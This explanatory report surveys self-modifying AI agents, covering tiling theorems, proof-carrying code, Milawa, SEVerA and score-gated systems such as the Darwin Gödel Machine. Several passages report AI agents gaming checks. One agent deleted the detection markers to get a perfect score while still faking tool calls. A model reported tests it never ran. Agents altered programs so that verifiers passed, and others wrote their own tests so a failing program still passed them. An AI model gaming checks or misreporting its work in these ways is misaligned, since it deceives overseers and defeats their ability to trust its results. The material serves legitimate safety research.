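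Let π be any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no self-modifications, so eff(π) is its own effective policy. Since π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, fairness implies that they have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good counterpart without self-modification.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because the agent settles all its choices in a single calculation, leaving no later decision for it to trust. The theorem therefore does not meet the Vingean principle of trust without exact prediction. A powerful agent also could not work this way, because even with only 10 observations and 10 possible actions for each, it would have to compare 10 billion policies.

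### Choosing one action at a time

A more realistic agent waits for an observation and then chooses its response. In the original version of updateless decision theory, it picks the action with the highest expected utility, given that its policy responds to the observation with that action. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button in each of two rounds. It knows which round it is in, but its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars for two greens, 5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the probability that it chooses red in the other round is more than two-thirds, red looks better, and it may end up with 5 dollars. It would be better off if it rewrote itself to choose a whole policy.

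A theorem for such agents has to rule out these traps. Demski and colleagues first do so by assuming that any policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good one action at a time. They consider this too convenient, because the agent then trusts itself only by virtue of an assumption that its decisions are good. Their main theorem replaces it with five assumptions about how the agent reasons:

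- **Limited Self-Modification:** each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** a self-modification is worth as much as its harmless look-alike, given that the policy already contains the forced response.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** the agent expects at least as much from leaving the other response to its own maximisation as from the best pair of responses it could name now.
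- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself at the other observation also belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it will choose by its rule, though it need not know what it will choose.

"Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option at which a quantity is highest. Leaving out some conditions on which actions count, and calling the observations "here" and "there", Faith in Joint Argmax requires

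maxₐ E[u | a here, the best response there] ≥ maxₐ,ᵦ E[u | a here, b there].

On the left, the agent knows the other response only by the description "the best", while on the right it knows exactly which action b is.

Fine-Grained Fairness implies that a self-modification is worth as much as some named pair of responses, and so no more than the best pair. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the best pair is worth no more than taking the best action here and leaving the other response to the agent's maximisation. Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure together imply that the agent expects that same value if it acts now and decides the other case in its usual way. The self-modification is therefore no better than some ordinary action, which proves the theorem.

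Without Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent may have a reason to restrict its own future choices. Suppose it expects a utility of 0.6 if it fixes tomorrow's move now. If it leaves the choice open, it thinks there is a 10% chance that tomorrow's calculation will go wrong and yield zero utility, and it expects 0.6 otherwise. Leaving the choice open then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the agent prefers to fix the move now.

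Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. The agent must estimate the value of its future action at least as highly as it would if it knew the action. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The theorem also requires an agent that can assign probabilities to its own probabilities. They hope to solve both problems by building on logical induction, but an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, which are close to arbitrary in a logical inductor. Their proposed fixes for this are conjectures.

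*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a self-published page written after September 2025, claims to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax. The site identifies its author only as Ed, a PhD student in mathematics. The page starts from a consequence of the proof above. If the agent's expectation falls short of the best pair by at most ε, a self-modification can be better by at most ε, since no other step in the proof enlarges the gap. The page then argues that an agent facing the same decisions repeatedly can learn in such a way that its average shortfall tends to zero.

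This learning result also has limitations. One version requires the agent's responses to different observations to be statistically independent. Another doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the best overall policy. A third requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often, which in the register task means writing wrong pairs that cost 1,000 dollars each. Faith in Joint Argmax should count as an unsolved problem until other mathematicians have checked the argument.

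### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

People who think formal self-trust matters usually have very long series of changes in mind. For the total risk of a billion changes to stay within 1%, each change can carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion. They doubt that tests or ordinary human reasoning can provide that much confidence in changes to an agent's own reasoning, and see formal proof as the only known way to reach it.

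Paul Christiano, who helped refine the 2013 tiling work at a MIRI workshop, and other critics think that ordinary empirical confidence or a fixed outer level would be enough. People rely on their own later reasoning without a proof that it is sound, and Löb's theorem does not stop an agent from doing the same because its reasoning has been reliable so far. The risks of successive changes also need not be independent. If one method checks and approves them all, evidence that the method is reliable supports every approval. But that evidence comes from past changes, and an agent that becomes much more capable may propose changes unlike any the method has handled.

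With a fixed outer level, a small program that never changes approves each new version of everything else. Supporters of the tiling research reply that their work began with requiring a safety proof for each change. If the new version acts on proofs, the outer program must still establish that those proofs are true. This is a problem only if both use the same theory. An outer program with T₁ can approve any number of successive versions that reason in T₀, because each approval comes from the outer program and not from the previous version. The arrangement doesn't allow improvements to the outer program, or inner versions with a theory as strong as T₁. Milawa, a theorem prover that replaces its own proof checker, shows that some changes of this kind are possible without full self-trust.

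Formal agents may also be a poor guide to real ones. Reviewers for Open Philanthropy understood MIRI to believe that practical systems would reason in a way "meaningfully analogous" to logic, and so would face the same obstacles. A MIRI author replied that practical systems need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do, and that logic was a tool for studying the problem.

Demski and colleagues concede that tiling theorems are far from offering significant practical advice. They pursue the theorems because an agent that expects its later self to choose badly has a motive to modify that self, and the modification may remove a safeguard its designers wanted to keep. This reason applies whether or not the agent relies on proofs or makes a billion changes.

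## Which working systems accept changes only with a proof?

Since the 1990s, engineers have built systems that accept a change only with a proof. These systems don't need the self-trust sought in the tiling research, because they separate proposing a change from checking it. An untrusted proposer, which may be a stranger, a compiler or a language model, supplies a change and a formal proof that the change meets a specification. A small proof checker in the trusted base accepts the change only if the proof is valid. A poor proposer will often fail to find a proof, but it cannot get the checker to accept a change that violates the specification.

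### Code that arrives with its proof

An application can run faster if some of its code runs in the operating system's kernel, but a fault there can damage everything on the machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed proof-carrying code, in which the kernel publishes a safety policy and accepts any machine code that comes with a proof that it obeys the policy.

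A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* set out the method in more detail. The policy states what each operation requires, such as a valid address for a memory read, and what must be true when the code returns. A fixed procedure combines the policy and the code into a verification condition, a logical statement that, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The supplier and the recipient both compute this statement. The supplier proves it, and the recipient checks the proof.

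The procedure works backwards through the code. For example, the policy for the guard in the register task could be that a child may write x and y only if x + y = 8 and x × y = 12.

| Line of code | What must be true before the line runs |
|---|---|
| 1. Stop unless x + y = 8 | If x + y = 8, then if x × y = 12, then x + y = 8 and x × y = 12 |
| 2. Stop unless x × y = 12 | If x × y = 12, then x + y = 8 and x × y = 12 |
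| 3. Write x and y | x + y = 8 and x × y = 12 |

The entry for line 1 is the verification condition for the whole program. It is true for all numbers and has a very short proof. If someone deletes line 2 before the code arrives, the recipient computes a different condition: "if x + y = 8, then x + y = 8 and x × y = 12". This is false when x and y are both 4, so neither the old proof nor any new one can prove it.

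Necula concludes that tampering is harmless because either the check fails, or the altered code still has a valid proof and is therefore safe. The recipient does not need a digital signature or to know who wrote the code. It has to trust only its own policy and the program that checks proofs against it.

For each loop, the supplier has to state an invariant, a property that holds each time the loop starts again. The recipient doesn't have to trust the invariant either, because the verification condition includes the claim that the loop preserves it.

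Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. They wrote the filters in hand-tuned assembly language. The system checked each filter's proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter without further safety checks. The filters were faster than ones built with three established methods, including a safe programming language. Necula and Lee said the main practical difficulty was generating proofs.

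The proofs cover only what the policy requires. One of Necula's examples is an assembly function that adds up the integers in a list. The proof shows that the function reads only valid memory and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. A function that always returned 0 would also pass, and so would one that never finished.

*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, a post by a former doctoral student of Necula's, suggests proof-carrying code for AI agents that exchange code with agents they do not trust. An agent could add a competitor's skill to its own program after running a proof checker. The post describes several kinds of policy. Functional correctness specifies exactly what the code must compute. Isolation, the subject of most early work on proof-carrying code, requires only that the code not interfere with other parts of the system. Preventing code from leaking a secret through its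 running time requires a separate policy.

### The old version as the specification

For most software, nobody has written down what each function should do, but when a new version replaces an old one, the old version can serve as the specification. Regression verification, which Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman developed in the late 2000s, tries to prove that the two versions return the same results wherever they should agree.

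Suppose the old version of a function adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and the new version does the addition in a different order:

- old: f(0) = 0, and otherwise f(n) = n + f(n − 1);
- new: g(0) = 0, and otherwise g(n) = g(n − 1) + n.

The proof assumes that the inner calls, f(n − 1) and g(n − 1), return the same unknown number u. The outer calls then return n + u and u + n, which are equal. This is a form of induction, so it isn't circular. If the versions ever disagreed, there would be an innermost call on which they disagreed, and the argument rules that out.

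The method doesn't need to know what the function computes, so it can be largely automatic. It can also fail on a correct change. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same results but has no inner call to match with f(n − 1), so this change needs a different proof.

Regression verification usually shows only that the old and new versions give the same output when both finish. A new version that runs forever would pass, so a separate proof must show that it stops. The method suits changes meant only to make an agent faster, such as the change to the sorting routine in the Gödel machine example. It can't show that a change in behaviour is an improvement, and it preserves old faults. If the old child writes 4 and 4, a new child that passes will do the same.

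### A theorem prover that replaces its own checker

Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, uses proofs to approve changes to its own proof checker. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how it works. Milawa's kernel has 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 define the first checker, which accepts only proofs that spell out every step in the basic rules of Milawa's logic, so the proofs are extremely long.

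A command called "switch" replaces the checker with one that accepts shorter proofs. The kernel carries out the command only if the current checker has accepted a proof of the fidelity claim:

for everything the new checker accepts as a proof, there is a proof of the same formula that the first checker accepts.

The claim requires the new checker to be sound, but not to be useful. Davis and Myreen note that installing a checker that rejects everything would be safe.

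A small example shows how one proves such a claim. The first checker has no rule for getting from "A or B" to "B or A", so a proof has to go through three lines:

1. A or B (already proved)
2. not A, or A (a basic rule)
3. B or A (another basic rule, applied to lines 1 and 2)

Davis wrote a function that takes any proof of "A or B" and adds the lines needed to prove "B or A". He proved that the output always ends in "B or A" and passes the first checker. A second checker can therefore safely accept "B or A" in one step, because a full proof exists even if nobody writes it out. The second checker accepts 26 new rules like this one.

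The first checker had to accept the proof of the second checker's fidelity claim, so that proof was written out in full. It includes 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. Full proofs for Milawa's most powerful methods would have been impossibly large, so Davis introduced the methods over ten replacements of the checker, which gives eleven levels. To show the effect, Davis and Myreen built a proof of one moderately difficult theorem at each level from 2 to 11. Their attempts at level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. Milawa stores proofs as nested pairs, so the table gives their size in pairs.

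| Level | What the checker newly accepts | Size of the proof (million pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules only | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Simple rules of propositional logic | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 1.5 hours |
| 7 | Splitting a goal into cases | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | Simple rewriting of formulas | 129 | 7 minutes |
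| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 3 minutes |

Milawa did not design its own replacements. Davis planned the argument in ACL2, an older prover, and rebuilt it in Milawa's user interface, which generated the proofs for the kernel. The interface lets users skip proofs and add any axiom, so its results can't be trusted until the kernel has checked them. Unlike the prover in Philipp's project, the kernel has no command for skipping a proof.

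### Why Löb's theorem does not stop Milawa

The fidelity claim does not state that what the new checker accepts is true. Write □₁P for "the first checker accepts a proof of P" and □₂P for the same statement about the second checker. The claim is then

□₂P → □₁P, for every formula P.

The parent in the register task needed □G(b) → G(b), an inference from the existence of a proof to a fact about the world. Löb's theorem blocks that inference. Milawa's claim is only that if one kind of proof exists, so does another. One can prove this by showing how to expand short proofs into long ones, without considering whether the statement P is true.

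According to Davis's page about Milawa at Kookamara, checker A verifies B, B verifies C, and so on through the series, and each checker accepts only formulas that A accepts. The proof about C may use steps that only B can check, but B accepts only what A could prove, so the claim about C is also a theorem for A. The eleven levels therefore share a single logic, and the theories do not have to get weaker from one level to the next.

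In return, Milawa never gains logical strength, so level 11 can prove only formulas that level 1 could also prove with enough time and memory. This guarantee is enough for a theorem prover, which has to accept only theorems. The parent can prove a similar claim about its proof-searching child, that the child writes a pair only if a proof exists that the pair is right. But this would not be enough for the parent, because if the axioms are wrong, the pair may be wrong too, and the parent would then lose 1,000 dollars.

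Milawa's users face the same risk. When a new checker accepts a formula, the kernel records it as a theorem, but nothing inside Milawa proves that such formulas are true. If Milawa's axioms were consistent but false, the first checker might even accept a proof of a false fidelity claim, and the new checker could then accept formulas that have no proof.

### A proof down to the machine code

Davis and Myreen dealt with this risk by using a different prover, HOL4, which has a stronger logic. They proved three things in it:

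- Milawa's logic proves only true formulas.
- The kernel's source code follows the logic correctly.
- Jitawa, a program they built to run the kernel, executes the source code correctly.

The last of these covers about 8,200 instructions of x86 machine code, the language of most desktop processors. Together, the results show that Milawa running on Jitawa never accepts a false formula. This holds however anyone uses the switch command, so it covers replacement checkers that nobody has written yet.

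Milawa's soundness proof doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because it comes from a stronger theory outside Milawa. HOL4 serves as the fixed outer level that some critics of the tiling research recommend. A proof in HOL4 covers an unlimited series of changes in advance, provided they stay within Milawa's original logic.

The trusted base still includes HOL4, the model of the processor, and about 400 lines of unverified C and assembly code that allocate memory and start the program. Going through all ten replacements takes five days on Jitawa, about eight times as long as on an ordinary Lisp system.

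### Guarantees that survive tuning

People wrote each of Milawa's checkers with a proof in mind. An agent built on a language model also contains weights, which nobody can verify in the same way. *SEVerA* leaves the weights unverified and proves properties of the program around them. As in the guarded child, ordinary code checks what the model produces, but here a language model, the planner, also writes that code and keeps rewriting it to improve the agent.

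The planner writes in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and may not call a model directly. It has to write a contract and a verified fallback for each call. When the agent runs, the model gets up to five attempts to meet the contract before the agent uses the fallback. After each failure, the next prompt includes the parts of the contract that the output violated.

Dafny then has to prove that the whole program meets the user's specification. The proof relies only on each model call's contract, so it holds for any weights. If the proof fails, the planner gets the error messages and tries again. If it succeeds, the framework may tune the weights. It then runs the agent on training examples and shows the planner where the agent scored badly. After at most ten rounds, the framework returns the verified agent with the highest score.

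One of the examples is to recover a formula from noisy measurements. The true formula is √(1.23x) for x ≥ 0, but the planner knows only the data and two lower bounds that the user has specified:

- f(x) ≥ x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1;
- f(x) ≥ √x for x of 1 or more.

The planner defines a component that uses a small neural network to produce a number between two limits. If the network's output falls outside the limits, the fallback replaces it with the nearer limit. One candidate program is f(x) = ax + b, where the networks supply values of a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny rejects this program because a and b might both be 0. The formula would satisfy both bounds if a and b were both 1, but the proof has to cover every value the networks could return.

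Another candidate is f(x) = a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. For x up to 1, x^d shrinks as d grows, so it is at least x^0.8. For x above 1, x^d grows with d, so it is at least √x. Multiplying by a, which is at least 1, cannot take the result below these bounds. Dafny accepts this program, and tuning then sets a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true formula.

Tuning could have produced a worse formula, but not one that breaks the bounds, because the code limits what the weights' outputs can do no matter how much the weights change. The Lipschitz-ball verifier instead protects its guarantee by limiting how far the weights may move.

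The contracts need not make the agent less capable. *SEVerA* proves that, under certain conditions, there is always a compliant agent at least as good as the unguarded model. The simplest such agent returns the model's output if it meets the specification and a fallback otherwise. This substitution never lowers the score if the scoring ranks every output that breaks the specification below every one that meets it. The proof also requires that a fallback exists and that a program can check any single output against the specification. These conditions are hard to meet in open-ended work. For example, no one knows how to write a check for "this advice is honest", or a fallback that always passes it.

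### What the tests found

The developers tested the framework on four kinds of task. Three of them used language models:

- In the Dafny tasks, the agent receives a program with a specification and adds hints that help the verifier prove it. It must not change the program itself.
- In τ²-bench, the agent handles customer-service conversations for a shop or an airline. Each action it takes has to follow company policy, for instance on refunds.
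- In GSM-Symbolic, the agent turns a school word problem into a mathematical expression. The expression has to be well formed.

The Dafny tasks used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and the others used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table gives the share of tasks each system solved, then the share in which it broke the specification.

| Test | Model alone | Best earlier method | Verified agent |
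|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, smaller set | 73.7% / 8.1% | 86.9% / 4.0% | 97.0% / 0% |
| Dafny, larger set | 68.7% / 10.3% | 81.6% / 8.2% | 89.1% / 0% |
| τ²-bench, shop | 11.3% / 76.3% | 42.2% / 0% | 53.6% / 0% |
| τ²-bench, airline | 13.2% / 68.4% | 39.4% / 0% | 52.6% / 0% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 38.3% / 10.6% | 44.7% / 2.1% | 66.0% / 0% |

The zeros follow from the proofs, so they mainly confirm that the assumptions held. The success rates are less certain because most of the test sets are small. On the airline test, which has about 40 conversations, the verified agent solved 52.6% with Qwen3-8B, while the earlier method, Agent-C, solved 47.3% with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is a difference of only about two conversations.

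The fourth task was to recover 35 formulas from data, as in the example above. The framework found a verified program for 33 of them and returned nothing for the other two. PySR, a widely used tool for this purpose, violated the specification on 22 of the 35. LLM-SR, which uses a language model, violated it on 11 or 12, depending on the noise. Even where these older tools met the specification, their average error was larger than the framework's.

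The developers think constraints improve performance by ruling out shortcuts and forcing the planner to look for better strategies. The gains over earlier methods do not come from the fallbacks, which alone solved at most 5.4% of tasks, except on the larger Dafny set, where some programs needed no hints. On τ²-bench, the search without constraints solved 49.4% of the shop conversations and 44.7% of the airline ones, but the developers also didn't tell the planner the policy in that version. Some or all of the remaining gain may therefore come from knowing the rules rather than from having to prove anything.

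Only the GSM-Symbolic experiment tested whether the guarantee survives tuning a language model, because Claude's weights are not public and tuning on the long τ²-bench conversations was too expensive. On GSM-Symbolic, tuning raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations. Rewarding the model only for meeting its contracts gave 55.3%, and rewarding it only for right answers gave 61.7%. The test set had about 50 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points, and the gain from rewarding only contracts is a single problem.

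The guarantee depends on the developers' unproved assumptions that the library functions do what their contracts state, that the axioms about these functions are true, and that Dafny correctly translates the verified program into the Python code that runs. The specifications also don't limit computing time or the number of model calls.

Other projects, such as Agent-C, leave the agent unverified and rely on a fixed layer around it that checks each action before it takes effect.

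### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

The difference between what a specification requires and what people want is often called the specification gap. The Dafny tests are a rare measurement of one form of it. The verifier reports success if it can prove the program it receives, even if the agent has quietly changed that program to make the proof easier. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), cited in *SEVerA*, found that agents using frontier models did this, for example by changing a variable's starting value. Earlier checks compared the text of the original and changed programs and missed such changes.

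The developers compared each program's structure before and after the agent's edits, ignoring the added hints. This let them catch and count the outputs that passed the verifier only because the agent had altered the program.

| Dafny test | System | Passed the verifier | Passed with the program unchanged | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set | Claude alone | 76.8% | 73.7% | 3.1% |
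| Smaller set | Search without constraints | 88.9% | 84.8% | 4.1% |
| Larger set | Claude alone | 71.1% | 68.7% | 2.4% |
| Larger set | Search without constraints | 84.8% | 79.2% | 5.6% |

On the smaller set, with about 100 test programs, the difference between 3.1% and 4.1% is one program. On the larger set, with about 700, false successes rose from about 17 with Claude alone to about 40 after the search, while the share of all outputs that broke the specification fell from 10.3% to 7.9%. The share of these bad outputs that passed the verifier therefore rose from about a quarter to about 70%. If this pattern is general, a gate that relies only on the verifier's result will become less reliable as agents improve, even though they break the rules less often.

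The benchmarks supplied the specifications in these tests, so the figures don't measure how often an AI system writes a wrong specification. *SEVerA* reduces that risk for the contracts its planner writes. If a contract is too weak, Dafny cannot derive the user's specification from it and rejects the program. People therefore don't have to read the contracts, but they do have to read the overall specification and the axioms, because no proof will reveal a mistake in those.

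An axiom printed in the paper shows how easily such a mistake can occur. For all real numbers x, d and e, it states that

if x ≤ 1 and d ≥ e, then x^d ≤ x^e.

This is true for x between 0 and 1, which is what the example needs. For x = −2, d = 2 and e = 1, however, it gives 4 ≤ −2. The error does no harm in the example, but if someone later added two true axioms, that x¹ = x and x² = x × x for every x, the axioms would contradict each other and Dafny could in principle prove any program correct.

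A specification can also be right but cover too little. On τ²-bench, every action of the verified agent followed company policy, yet it failed to resolve almost half of the customers' requests. On GSM-Symbolic, a third of the expressions were wrong, although all were well formed. These failures are easy to see because the benchmarks also measure success. Where nobody measures success, a valid proof may be the only evidence about a change. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* warns that proving the wrong property can leave people worse off by giving them a false sense of security.

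The rule against altering the program closes one such gap, but people added it because they had caught agents exploiting that gap. A proof-based gate can enforce such a rule on every input once someone has written it down. People still have to run the changed agent and look at what it does to find out which rules are missing.

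## What happens when test scores decide which changes are kept?

Most agents that now rewrite themselves do so without proofs. A gate runs the changed agent on a set of tasks and keeps or rejects the change based on the score. This works for changes whose benefit nobody could specify or prove, and it has led to large gains. It has also let through changes that raised the score without improving the agent, and changes that were safe during testing but became unsafe later.

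Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known system of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new testing tool may help one language model and hinder another. Their system replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with a coding benchmark, which is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic tests.

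### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The machine starts with one coding agent, a language model in a simple scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views and overwrites files. The model's weights never change, so every modification is to the scaffold's code. An archive stores the agents, and each round can add one:

1. The machine picks a parent from the archive at random. A high score improves an agent's chances and having many working children reduces them, but no agent's chance is ever zero.
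2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and implements it in its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On the benchmark SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to a total of 200.
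5. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. The machine discards the rest.

The gate is very permissive, since a low score only makes an agent less likely to have children. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because some changes help only later. In rounds 4 and 56 of the SWE-bench run, a child scored lower than its parent but later had descendants that outscored all their predecessors. A version of the machine that always built on its latest agent did worse, because one bad edit made later improvements harder. A version in which the original agent wrote all the edits also did worse. The agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

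### What it gained

After 80 rounds with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and began to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

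These figures date from 2025, and SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rates it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). An OpenAI audit in February 2026 found that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The first and last agents in the SWE-bench run used the same model, so earlier exposure to the problems would have helped both. Faulty tests are harder to discount, because selecting edits by score also favours those that happen to suit the faults.

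The Polyglot run shows how selection can inflate a score. The share of tasks solved rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

Tests not used in the search are better evidence. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the original agent. The agent developed on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, only slightly more than the original agent's 20.0%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, while the original scaffold solved 19.0%.

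Ren and colleagues describe several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search using the results of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

### A perfect score from a deleted marker

Zhang and colleagues also used the machine to try to stop agents from inventing tool results. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one log, it reported six passing tests that it had never run.

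To detect this, the scaffold added markers to its record of every real tool call. A model that imitated a tool call copied the markers too, so markers in the model's own text revealed a fake call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points, the first for avoiding fake calls and the second for using tools whenever it called the model.

One agent scored 1.67 legitimately. Its lineage had tried methods such as removing fake tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. The second edit replaced the markers with a different record format, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool results, but it no longer had markers to copy, so the check found nothing.

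Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they left it visible. They could trace the perfect score to the recorded edit because the archive preserves the history of every agent's code, and they print the lines where the edit removed the markers. They do not report what first made them suspicious, and nothing about the score itself was suspicious.

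Hiding the check was not enough because the check relied on records that the agent's own code produced. A record kept by the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent runs) would have survived the edit.

### Agents that write their own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) let agents write their own tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model rewrote a program that plays an Atari video game, along with the program's tests. The model received the results of those tests. The experimenters also ran the programs in hidden games where the controls behaved slightly differently, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action.

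OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished with a perfect score on its own tests in all five games:

| Game | Random play | Human player | GPT-5.5's program in hidden games | GPT-5.5's program on its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 100% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 | 100% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 | 100% |

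In all 35 combinations of seven models and five games, the final program scored at least 70% on its own tests, but 15 of the programs played worse than random. Moser and colleagues had proved that a bounded score can rise while the true score falls, and much the same happened here.

Some agents never found a good strategy and wrote tests that a bad one could pass, while others found a good strategy and then lost it. In one Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the hidden score fell from 17.6 to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while the program kept passing almost all its own tests. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a model that misunderstands how the ball moves can write the same mistake into both the program and its tests.

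Rules about how the agent may write its tests did not solve the problem. One rule let the agent change its tests only to make them stricter. Another required the program to outperform a trivial program. On Breakout, each rule led to worse results for four of six models than having no rule. An agent can make its tests stricter for situations it already handles and still leave the difficult ones untested.

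Guo and colleagues also give a general limit. Let α be the probability that a gate rejects a harmless change, and β the probability that it accepts a harmful one. If the gate uses only evidence that the agent can see, then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

P₊ and P₋ are the probability distributions of this evidence for harmless and harmful changes. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Suppose harmless changes pass the agent's tests 99% of the time and harmful ones 95%, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance is then 0.04, so the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.96. Deciding by coin toss would be almost as good, with a sum of 1. As with Scrivens's bound, lowering this minimum requires evidence that separates harmless changes from harmful ones more clearly.

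An agent's account of its own work does not always mislead a judge. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), language models judged code patches with or without the final message from the agent that wrote them. For patches that failed the benchmark's tests, including the message changed the acceptance rate by −1.5 to +0.6 percentage points, depending on the judge, and no change was distinguishable from zero. These judges could also read the patch, so they did not have to rely on the agent's claims.

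### Tests the agent cannot see

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is a hidden audit. A separate program runs the current version and the proposed one in games the agent never sees, and gives them audit scores b and c. It accepts the change if

c ≥ b − max(δ_min, ρ|b|),

where δ_min and ρ set how large a drop it tolerates, so that small chance differences do not block a change. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted its proposal. After a rejection, both the program and its tests go back to their previous state.

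On Breakout, all six models finished with better programs under the audit than without any protection. Gemini-3-Flash scored 30.0 with the audit and 7.9 without it. When the experimenters showed the agents their audit scores, five models did worse and one did equally well. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro fell the most, from 35.1 to 12.7. The size of that fall is very uncertain, because each figure is the mean of only three runs and Doubao's runs under the audit spanned 52 points.

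A smaller trial with four models gave every method the same number of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 without a gate and 15.4 with the hidden audit. A gate that relied on the agent's own tests but restored the last accepted version after a failure scored 13.9, so about four-fifths of the improvement came without any hidden test. Guo and colleagues conclude that some signal outside the agent's control is necessary, but in this trial most of the benefit came from being able to go back to an earlier version. The hidden audit had a larger lead in the main experiment, which was a less fair comparison because it didn't equalise the number of proposals.

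A hidden audit can also be wrong, because it is only a sample. In one run, the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 after a change, while performance in the separate final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

### Safe when tested, unsafe later

A change that passes good tests can become unsafe later if its surroundings change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that act only with permission. The editing model stayed the same throughout each run, and its edits were usually meant to make the program cheaper to operate.

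In one example, the original program, called the founder, checks for permission before every action. An edited version saves the result and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. It passes every test and uses fewer resources. The service then introduces delegated permissions, which depend on a permission that someone else holds. If that person loses their permission, the version number of the user's token doesn't change, so the edited program keeps acting without permission. The founder remains correct because it checks before every action.

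After a change of this kind, 22 of 24 programs edited by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were unsafe. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to leave permitted work undone. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did all the founders.

New tests exposed the failures, and ordinary editing soon repaired them, but a repair helps only if the system selects the repaired program. In a further 48 runs, the experimenters used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive. When the system selected by recorded scores, an unsafe program stayed in first place up to round 100 in 22 runs, although the archive in each of those runs contained a correct program. The unsafe programs' high scores dated from before the rules changed. When the experimenters reran the current tests on the stored programs and selected by the new results, all 48 runs produced a program that was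 fully correct on those tests. Independent tests with new combinations of events still found 6 of the 48 programs unsafe, so even the updated tests had gaps.

Which program the system retests also matters. In another comparison of 72 runs, retesting only the program that the model would edit next left 22 unsafe programs in use, the same number as with no retesting. Retesting the program that would run reduced that number to zero on the original tests.

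A gate can detect a failure and still leave the failed program in use. Many systems keep the current program if no proposal passes, even when the current program has itself failed the tests. The experimenters gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 failed programs to repair. In 14 of the 84 attempts, every proposal failed. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program in all 14 cases, while returning to the founder gave a safe one in all 14.

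### Going back to a version that works

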